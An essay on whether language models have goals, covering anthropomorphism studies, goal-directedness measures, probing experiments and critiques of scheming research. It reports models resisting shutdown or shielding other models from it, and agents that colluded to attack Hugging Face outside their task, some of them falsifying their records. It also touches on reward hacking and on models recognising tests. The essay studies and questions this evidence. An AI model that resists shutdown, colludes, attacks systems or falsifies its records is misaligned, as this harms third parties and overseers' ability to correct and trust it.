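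People also see purposes in things that don't seem to be trying to do anything. For *Human function compunction* (2009), Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked adults to judge explanations such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". People who had to answer quickly accepted more of these than people who had time to think, but they made no more mistakes about explanations that didn't mention a purpose, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes. Experiments in *Means to an end* replicated the effect of time pressure, and *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) reports it among physical scientists. Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default* (2013) describes that study of 80 scientists as evidence of a belief they "can't escape". But the scientists accepted fewer purpose-based explanations when they had no time limit, so they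 could at least restrain the habit.

In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people treat some things as human more than others, and do so more at some times than at others: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, the wish to understand and predict what something will do, and the wish for company. All three would affect a lonely man using an unpredictable chatbot that calls itself "I". Only the first has much to do with the chatbot itself, and it depends on how human the chatbot seems, which may not be a good guide to whether it has goals.

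### What people attribute to language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested how easily such judgements change. They randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among those who watched the companion video and 2.40 among the others. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities mentioned in the video, and they found the effect again nine months later in a study of 604 people.

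The language models were the same whichever video people had watched, so the video must have caused the difference in ratings. To that extent, the ratings were a poor guide to the models. But the difference was only about a third of a point, and most ratings were low. Ratings averaged 4.60 for capacities such as remembering and computing, and 1.75 for the group that included intentions, beliefs and free will. This suggests that many people who talk about what a chatbot wants would hesitate to say it has intentions if asked directly.

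Specialists use this language too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined the abstracts of over 200,000 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. They used a program to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of a word like "model". Among papers about language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% to 48%. These figures measure wording, and some researchers may have written that a model "decides" something for the same reason that Heider and Simmel wrote that a triangle fights.

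### Learning from people who had goals

Language models resemble people in many more ways than a rustle in the grass resembles an animal, because developers train them on text by people who wanted things, made plans and kept secrets. If someone asks a model to continue a diary that begins "This year I am determined to", it will write a plausible ambition, because diaries that begin like this usually contain one. It would do so whether or not anything like that ambition guided its behaviour.

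Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for cases where the impression that a machine has a mind is stronger than the evidence. They add that some attributions of mental states to machines could still be correct. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that whatever produces fluent and responsive language has a mind. For most of history this rule was rarely wrong, because almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person.

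People usually find out what someone wants by asking. This works badly with a language model, because its answers, including its denials, come from the same training as the diary. In *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?*, Ali Hasan (2024) quotes ChatGPT as saying that it gave "the illusion of understanding" but lacked true comprehension. Anyone who discounts a chatbot's claim to have wishes should also discount this denial.

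Hasan counts anthropomorphism as a bias only when it departs systematically from the truth or from what the evidence supports. Someone who says a robot walks like a human may be right. He also thinks people who overestimate chatbots are making a fairly reasonable mistake. The natural explanation for a coherent answer to a complicated question is that whoever gave it understood the question. The reasons for doubting this are technical, and he fears few people will know them or remember to apply them.

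### The debunking argument

These findings support a debunking argument about goals in language models:

1. People tend to judge that a system has goals when it shows certain cues, such as fluent language in the first person.
2. Because of their training, language models would show these cues whether or not their behaviour was goal-directed.
3. If people would make a judgement whether or not it was true, the fact that they make it is weak evidence that it is true.
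4. So the impression that a language model has goals is weak evidence that it does.

This conclusion follows from the premises, although nobody has measured the likelihood ratio that would show how weak the evidence is. It applies only to people who rely on the impression. An engineer who has seen a program reach the same outcome from many starting points, changing its route whenever it was blocked, has other evidence. It is the kind that Gergely and Csibra's infants seemed to look for, and the argument doesn't discredit it.

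Some people go further and conclude that language models have no goals, or that asking whether they do is confused. Each conclusion needs another argument.

### From weak evidence to no goals

*AI and World Models* (2026) describes the human instinct to see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. It also calls the idea that language models have mental states like a person's a "false assumption". The instinct can't show that the assumption is false, because people would have the instinct whether or not the assumption were true. Showing that it is false requires an account of how the models work.

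Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that a model's training or mechanism explains its behaviour, so there is no need to appeal to mental states. They say such an argument succeeds only if the explanation from training or mechanism competes with the one from mental states, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better of the two.

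Explaining a machine's behaviour by its goals is often compatible with explaining it by its mechanism, just as an account of mental arithmetic is compatible with an account of the neurons that carry it out. Knowing that a language model works by multiplying large tables of numbers doesn't settle whether the multiplication is organised around reaching an outcome.

The claim that a model "only predicts the next word" has the same weakness. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic task as well as a prediction task. A model might therefore learn to reason by learning to predict. It might also learn to do something like pursue a goal by learning to predict people who were pursuing goals, but this possibility isn't evidence that it has.

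Even when the explanations compete, the one without mental states may not be better. It is simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it predicts the next word" fits any output and so doesn't help anyone predict a particular one. By contrast, if we say that a program is trying to win at chess, we can expect it to protect its king and check whether it does.

Training can fully explain some behaviour. A model that has learned from many descriptions of pain can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Likewise, a chatbot can say that it wants to see the ocean whether or not it does. It is less clear that training on such sentences explains away a long series of actions that keeps returning to one outcome after interruptions.

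Chess programs and route planners are goal-directed in the sense defined above, and engineers know this from how they built them. A debunker could argue instead that goals are very unlikely in a computer program, so without the impression we would have little reason to suspect one. The debunker would then need to explain why language models are less likely to be goal-directed than chess programs or route planners.

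### From weak evidence to a confused question

The human habit of seeing goals everywhere doesn't dissolve the question "Does this model have goals?", because the answer could still be yes or no. Similarly, people readily see faces in clouds, but it still makes sense to ask whether there is a face at the window.

The word "goal" could still cause a confusion like the one about the falling tree. One person may mean a conscious desire, and another may mean only that the behaviour is organised around an outcome. If they agree about everything the model does and how it does it, and neither thinks it is conscious, they are arguing about a word. Once they notice this, they can still ask whether the behaviour is organised around an outcome and, if so, which one. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models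 if these words don't imply consciousness, but that people should be much more cautious about attributing conscious experience.

### Pinker on the urge to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker uses a debunking argument against the fear that intelligent machines will try to take over the world. In a 2015 essay and his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people with this fear confuse intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, with motivation. Intelligence doesn't determine what the goal is. In humans, it comes with a desire for status and power because both evolved in a species whose members competed with one another. People therefore imagine a brilliant machine with the ambitions of a dominant male primate. Pinker finds it telling that they rarely imagine one that solves problems and has no interest in ruling anybody.

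This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a very intelligent machine would naturally want power. Pinker also gives a reason to think the feeling is wrong. Natural selection produced the urge to dominate, whereas engineers design machines. He dismisses the fear as a projection and doesn't ask for better tests of whether a model seeks power. But he still thinks it is worth asking what a machine's goals are, and he thinks the answer depends on what its designers build into it.

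Pinker's argument doesn't address everyone who worries about powerful AI. Many of them agree that intelligence and goals are separate. Some rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A machine with a dull goal might then seek power without any urge to dominate. This idea may be wrong, but a person could accept it without imagining the machine as a primate. Pinker's argument also assumes that designers can reliably give a machine the goals they intend.

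### What happened to the talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise the evidence that AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want them to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers, who raised her like a child, were delighted. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in the African jungle.

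Terrace then went through recordings of Nim's lessons and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim also seemed to be signing almost at random until he got what he wanted. In one 16-sign "sentence", he repeatedly asked for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues think many scheming studies have similar faults. The studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack comparison conditions and clear criteria for scheming, and describe the results in words like "pretend" and "willing". In one widely repeated story, the language model GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the site for the model.

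An alarming story can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as it can and then shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but is also told that another is better. This model might waver in much the same way, and nobody would take that as a threat to humanity.

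Summerfield and colleagues also observe that most of the researchers belong to a close community that already worries about AI, and may therefore read too much into their results. This is a debunking argument, and it gives readers a reason to be careful with the researchers' interpretations. But the field has high standards for releasing data and code, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge, so readers can often check a claim without trusting the person who made it.

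Summerfield and colleagues ask for better tests and say they are not dismissing the possibility of scheming. The history of ape language research supports this approach. When Terrace discovered the prompting, he undercut the evidence that Nim could use language. His analysis of Nim's signs also gave evidence that Nim was not forming sentences. This provided an answer to whether Nim had learned a language, and nobody had to call the question meaningless. The criticisms of scheming studies apply to work published by the middle of 2025, so they don't show what better-controlled experiments on later models would find.

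### Reasons to distrust the denial

People can also be biased against seeing minds. The primatologist Frans de Waal invented the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to recognise humanlike traits in other animals. When two chimpanzees kiss after a fight, some scientists would rather call it mouth-to-mouth contact than reconciliation. De Waal argued that if closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is often that their mental processes are similar. His argument depends on shared ancestry, so it doesn't apply directly to language models, which resemble people because they learned from human text.

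Another mistake, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, is to compare an animal or a machine with an exaggerated picture of what humans can do. Grzankowski and colleagues give a fitting example. Critics have said that language models can't reason because they give the usual answer to a familiar riddle even after someone has changed its details. But many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. If such a mistake showed that models can't reason, it would show the same about people. Similarly, someone who says a model has no goals because its choices vary with the wording of a request should check how much people's choices vary with wording too.

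According to Freire and colleagues, René Descartes considered the ability to use words appropriately in any situation the only reliable outward sign of thought, and argued that neither machines nor animals had it. Many people now deny that a machine's fluent language is a sign of thought. They may be right to change the test, since they know how the machine learned to talk. But someone who changed it only to keep thought for humans would make the same denial even if it were false.

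The argument against trusting people's impressions that machines have goals could also be used against their denials. If people would deny that machines have goals whether or not the machines have them, their denials are weak evidence too. Discrediting the denials doesn't restore the original impressions as evidence. Someone who accepts both arguments should give little weight to either reaction and examine the machine.

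### Arguments from training

Several arguments about goals in AI start from how developers train the systems, so explaining an observer's intuition doesn't weaken these arguments. In one of them, Hasan argues that chatbots don't understand what people say to them, because a language model responds to patterns in the placement of symbols rather than to their meaning. He supports this with simple questions that ChatGPT got wrong in May 2024, but those mistakes are weak evidence about later models. The general argument faces Grzankowski and colleagues' objection that a system could learn to reason in order to predict text.

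Summerfield and colleagues give three reasons to think that scheming is possible in theory. The first concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. When developers specify the reward badly, systems often find ways to earn it that nobody wanted. The many documented cases of this count against Pinker's assumption that designers can choose a machine's goals. But a system that has learned a trick for earning reward may have acquired only a habit. To show that it has a goal, researchers would need to test whether it finds another way to earn the reward when the trick stops working.

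The next reason is that the training text describes many human schemes, which models could copy. The debunking argument relied on the same fact. A model trained on what people write about their plans can talk about plans it doesn't have, but it may also learn how to carry out a plan. Training on human text therefore makes a model's talk weaker evidence that it has a goal, but doesn't make it less likely to have one.

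Finally, AI systems already take useful steps that nobody told them to take. A system working on a coding problem may download software that it needs. The download serves the user's request to solve the problem, even though it looks like a goal the user didn't specify. Such steps aren't yet evidence that a system has a goal that conflicts with everything the user asked for, which would be a much larger departure.

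## What can still be asked and tested about a model's behaviour

In 1904 crowds came to a courtyard in Berlin to see a horse called Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his foot. A sceptic could have said that people believed in Hans because they readily see a mind in anything that gives correct answers. But they would have done so whether or not Hans could count, so the explanation would have left open what the horse was doing.

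In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that settled the question. He showed Hans numbered cards and asked him to tap each number. When the questioner knew what was on the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew, he was right in 8% of 49. To test Hans's addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when both men knew both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue could not explain the failures.

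Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in only 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, but in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked upwards a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this. Pfungst confirmed that the movements were the cause by making them on purpose, which let him control the tapping, and by suppressing them, which made Hans fail.

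A theory about gullible spectators could not have predicted any of these numbers. The experiments also showed that Hans couldn't count, but he may well have had a goal unrelated to arithmetic. He got bread, carrot or sugar for correct answers, and when the blinders hid the questioner, he strained to see him and tore at his lines, which he had never done before.

### The replacement question

Researchers can study language models in a similar way if they replace "Does the model want this?" with a question that experiments can answer: does the hypothesis that the model is pursuing a particular goal predict its actions in new conditions better than rival hypotheses do? The usual rivals are that the model is imitating its training text, following an instruction or reacting to a cue in its input.

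Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps recommending one brand of kettle, Alder. It might be pursuing the goal of selling Alder kettles, or imitating the reviews in its training text, most of which praise Alder. The shop may have told it to recommend Alder to anyone who asks which kettle to buy, or the chatbot may choose the first kettle in the catalogue. All four hypotheses predict the recommendations customers have already seen, so the shop needs to change the conditions one at a time to tell them apart.

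| Hypothesis | Alder moves to the end of the catalogue | The shop removes any instruction | A customer asks how to repair a kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of selling Alder kettles | Still recommends Alder | Still recommends Alder | Steers the customer towards a new Alder |
| Imitating reviews | Still recommends Alder | Still recommends Alder | Gives repair advice |
| Following an instruction | Still recommends Alder | Stops | Gives repair advice |
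| Choosing the first kettle listed | Stops | Still recommends Alder | Gives repair advice |

Only the repair question can distinguish whether the chatbot has the goal or is imitating reviews. If it steered people with broken kettles towards a new Alder, and found another way to do so when the shop blocked the usual one, the goal would be by far the best explanation. In terms of Bayes' rule, a test is good when its likely results are much more probable under one hypothesis than under another.

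The shop should write down the predictions before it runs the test. Otherwise, if the chatbot gave honest repair advice, someone could say that it was winning the customer's trust to sell her a kettle later, and no result would count against the claim that it has this goal.

A model can have a goal and also be following an instruction. A shop's chatbot that overcomes obstacles to do what the shop told it is still goal-directed. The instruction is a competing explanation only when someone claims that the model has a goal nobody gave it.

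### How fully a model uses its abilities

Some formal measures of goal-directedness are close to this replacement question. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how directed a system is towards a goal by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it is optimising for that goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) recounts the MacDermott group's example of a mouse in a maze, which is highly goal-directed if it always turns towards the cheese but not if it wanders at random.

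A mouse with a poor sense of smell might look as if it were wandering even if it was searching as hard as it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare how well a model does with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

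A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are modest.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error. Suppose that towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, and the model could average 17 if it measured as carefully as it can. If its towers average 16, it scores 0.5.

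To find out how carefully a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In another task, the model had to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced its move with a random one or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

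Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, even when they had no more than five blocks to arrange. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest.

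The scores measured something different from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but it got a low score because it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly when Everitt and colleagues made a tower fall and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. In tests on one model, telling it to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

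A low score can have more than one explanation. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model might stop measuring early because it is directed towards brevity as well as a tall tower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Their method can't discover a goal that nobody gave the model, which is the kind of goal most people who worry about AI want to know about. The models they tested are also old now, and all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

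### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose inner workings anyone can examine. They gave it a map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

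The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Those mistakes could come from a lack of ability, so Arghal and colleagues also changed the grids without making them harder, by rotating them, reflecting them, or swapping the starting square with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. If the model had been relying on a habit such as moving up and to the right, reflecting the grid should have made it do worse.

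They then added a key. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In another there was no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In this grid, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

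Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a cue from its training text was competing with the goal in its prompt. Someone who saw only the grid with the door would have had no reason to suspect this, because fetching the key was also the right way to reach the goal there.

The researchers trained probes, small programs trained to read information from the model's activations. The best probe correctly identified what was in each square about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but was poor at finding walls.

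The map helps to explain some of the mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. A model with a wrong map could take a wrong turn while still pursuing its goal, as a driver with an old road atlas might. Some of these moves could have matched the map by chance, since the model had only four possible moves and more than one was often correct. Overall, slightly more of the model's moves were correct on the real grid (about 87%) than on the recovered map (82.5%), perhaps because the probe had to choose a single square for the goal when the activations indicated only a rough area.

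Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's first move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded just before the model gave that move, compared with 25% for a random guess. Its best result for predicting all five of the first moves was 7%, from activations recorded before the model began to reason, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses.

These results show that the activations contain information about the goal and the next few moves, but not that the model uses this information to choose its moves. Pfungst established what caused the tapping by making the head movements himself. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by replacing activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, at particular points in the text. They say establishing a causal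 link remains an open challenge.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want the cheese now or be content to have it later. Researchers have to choose a description of the goal before they can measure anything, and there are always more detailed descriptions that fit the same behaviour.

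They add that measures can give strange results when a system's choices make no difference. If a black hole in the maze will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, even a mouse that wanders at random behaves as it would if it wanted to fall in. Measuring is also much harder with a second mouse, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve these problems. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese, and different systems might pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how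 well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

This experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the classifier may have been the wrong kind to find the difference. Arghal and colleagues had an easier task, since they looked at the activity of a single model while it worked. Their probe did find the goal's approximate position.

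The problem of describing the goal is more serious, but experiments can reduce it. If someone replaces the cheese with yellow plastic and the mouse loses interest, it wasn't just after something yellow. If it ignores cheese after a large meal of grain, "relieving hunger" describes its goal better than "getting cheese". At some point, two descriptions will predict the same behaviour in every condition anyone cares about, and choosing between them will be a matter of convenience. Even then, not all descriptions are equally good, and "the mouse is looking for cheese" can still be much better than "the mouse is avoiding cheese".

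Rajcic and Søgaard appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his terms, people take "the intentional stance" towards something when they predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They do this with a chess program when they expect it to protect its king. On Dennett's account, something has a goal if taking this stance reliably predicts what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard say that several interpretations can work equally well, so anyone who adopts his account has to give up on objective measurement.

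Dennett drew a different conclusion in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the details, whether or not anybody has noticed it. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Some groups of squares, called "gliders", seem to travel across the grid as a unit. A person who tracks them can predict much of what will happen faster than someone who works out every square. On Dennett's view, the gliders are real patterns even though the squares only switch on and off.

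Dennett accepted that two people could describe the same behaviour using different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. So he would agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that a goal need not be a separate item inside the machine. But whether a description predicts a machine's behaviour, and does so better than a rival, doesn't depend on the observer. Two people with rival descriptions can test them by betting on what a model will do next and seeing who wins more often.

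Rajcic and Søgaard also warn that researchers who look for intentional behaviour will "of course find instances of it". That is true if researchers count any behaviour that a goal could explain, but not if they test whether the goal explains the behaviour better than rival explanations do, because it may not. Hans's supposed understanding of arithmetic explained his behaviour far worse than its rivals did. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. Researchers need little more than that to study the replacement question.

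### When beliefs and goals are both uncertain

A mouse that runs away from cheese may not be hungry, or may think the cheese is in a trap. To infer its goal from its behaviour, we need to know something about its beliefs, and vice versa. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that this is manageable for animals, because we can be fairly sure they want to eat, escape, fight or mate. With a language model, researchers are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals.

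To test whether a program reliably detects deception, researchers need examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and with language models it is hard to be certain which is which. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. To find out which of these a model most resembles, researchers have to change the circumstances. If the dog's owner is obviously sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit.

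Language models complicate such tests because a new prompt can change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini stuck to this claim so firmly that they think the prompt may have changed its belief about its identity. If so, it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen. In a different test, the prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent who had to answer the President's questions about a security breach. It replied that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention, which looks more like writing fiction than trying to deceive anyone.

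In a conversation, a model also has few chances to do anything that contradicts its words. If a man says he has no money and then buys a car, the purchase shows he was lying. If a chatbot's statements conflict, it may be unclear which, if any, reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that write software or do other practical tasks may be easier to interpret, though their behaviour also has more possible explanations.

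A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whereas Hans did not know what Pfungst was trying to find out. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the kind of prompt that contained the secret agent and asked what job the prompt's author probably had, it often answered that they were an AI safety researcher. A model that can tell when researchers are testing it might behave differently at other times, so its behaviour in a test is good evidence only if the test resembles ordinary use.

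### Why some models resisted shutdown

Researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that models sometimes interfered with a shutdown when they still had problems to solve. This could suggest a goal of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* re-examines the experiment. DeepMind's researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they rewrote the prompt to say clearly that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance disappeared.

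Rewriting the prompt was a good test of whether the model had a strong goal of staying switched on, because a model with that goal should have resisted after the change as well. But an online commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* suggested another explanation. The model may recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals but not value this enough to disobey a clear instruction, which also predicts that the resistance will disappear. Another commenter replied that the model only needed to recognise that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its present task, and that the experiment gave little further evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

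These two explanations predict the same result with the clearer prompt, so researchers would need a condition in which their predictions differ. For example, they could announce a shutdown after the model had finished its work, without telling it whether to allow the shutdown. A model that resisted only to finish the task would then have no reason to resist.

The later paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which interfered with the shutdown to complete a simple task. How often they interfered depended on how clearly and forcefully they were instructed to allow shutdown. But they were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if unclear priorities were the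 whole explanation.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a related disagreement. A Google DeepMind team found that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress the importance of its goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had found models protecting other models from shutdown. In one set of trials, Gemini 3 Flash did so 99.7% of the time for a model it had a history of friendly interactions with. Song, whose team ran these experiments, told Fortune that the prompts contained no language stressing the goal. If she is right, such language can't explain her results, though the models might still have been imitating stories about loyalty. Varying the history between the models, or replacing the other model with an ordinary program, would help test this.

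### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than looking for the answers to their test.

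The agents' circumstances support this. Many had concluded, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible. They had also found a way to produce the final answers, but expected the scorer to reject any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. Stolen answers would therefore have seemed of little use to them, while information about the scorer would have seemed valuable. According to METR, the scorer probably didn't check how answers were reached. As with the model and its blurred map, the agents' behaviour makes sense only given their probably mistaken belief about the scorer.

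A simpler hypothesis is that each agent was trying to pass its own test. That doesn't easily explain why some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. A goal of helping the group would explain this, but other agents had asked them to take part, sometimes insistently, so they may only have been complying. METR reports that agents which joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They also wrote that it would be useful and that they wanted to help their peers.

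One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked what we can learn from this agent. At the least, its response shows that the agents did not all behave the same way. Comparing the messages it read with those the others read might reveal which messages affected how the agents responded.

The best test would be to run the agents again in altered conditions, for instance after telling them exactly how the scorer works. If METR is right, they should then leave Hugging Face alone. But METR's investigators had no access to the main model involved. The agreed scope of their work also left out whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a thorough investigation should cover this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause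 investigations*. Its judgement about motive is therefore an explanation of past behaviour that nobody has yet tested on anything new.

### Does reading transcripts bring the bias back?

METR and Google DeepMind both relied partly on the reasoning that models write out before they act. This reasoning is fluent, first-person text about plans and wishes, the kind of text that makes people see goals in machines. Rajcic and Søgaard object that interpreting it by hand is highly subjective, and earlier critics of research on scheming made a similar point about anecdotes.

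Written reasoning is still better evidence than a chatbot's answer to "What do you want?" Smith and colleagues say that current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. If the text is part of how a model works out what to do, it should help predict the model's later actions, and researchers can check whether it does. Smith and colleagues also warn that the written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what produced an action, and that more capable models may be able to plan without writing anything.

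The number of transcripts creates another difficulty. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. A language model has learned from human descriptions of motives, so it may make some of the same mistakes as a human reader. If so, agreement between the two would add little evidence. The agents in about 7% of the transcripts had also falsified parts of the record. METR found only small cases of this but couldn't rule out others.

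Pfungst's experiments suggest some precautions. He made sure that the questioner didn't know the answer, and when Hans still gave the correct day of the week for 4 dates out of 14, he looked for the reason. It turned out that the horse's keeper, who was present, knew those four answers. People who read transcripts could likewise work without knowing which prompt the model had received or which hypothesis their colleagues favoured. They could read the first half of a transcript, write down what they expect the model to do next, and compare this with the second half. Other readers could make the same predictions from a list of the model's actions with its reasoning removed. If they did equally well, the reasoning would have given the first readers the impression of a mind without helping them predict the model's behaviour.

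Google DeepMind's researchers also tested their interpretation of Gemini's reasoning by making the instruction in the prompt clearer. If they had misread the reasoning, the change might well have had no effect. Their interpretation could have been biased, but the result didn't depend on how they felt about the transcript.

### "Does it really want this?"

Suppose researchers test the kettle chatbot thoroughly and find that the goal of selling Alder kettles predicts its behaviour much better than any rival explanation. The shop then knows enough to decide whether to keep using the chatbot. Someone may still ask whether the chatbot really wants to sell kettles.

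The tests don't show whether the chatbot feels any desire, if that is what she means to ask. A chess program pursues checkmate, but few people think it would be disappointed to lose. Whether a machine could feel anything is part of the dispute about consciousness, and predicting its behaviour more accurately won't settle that. The tests also don't show whether it would be wrong to frustrate the chatbot's goal, which may depend on whether the chatbot has feelings.

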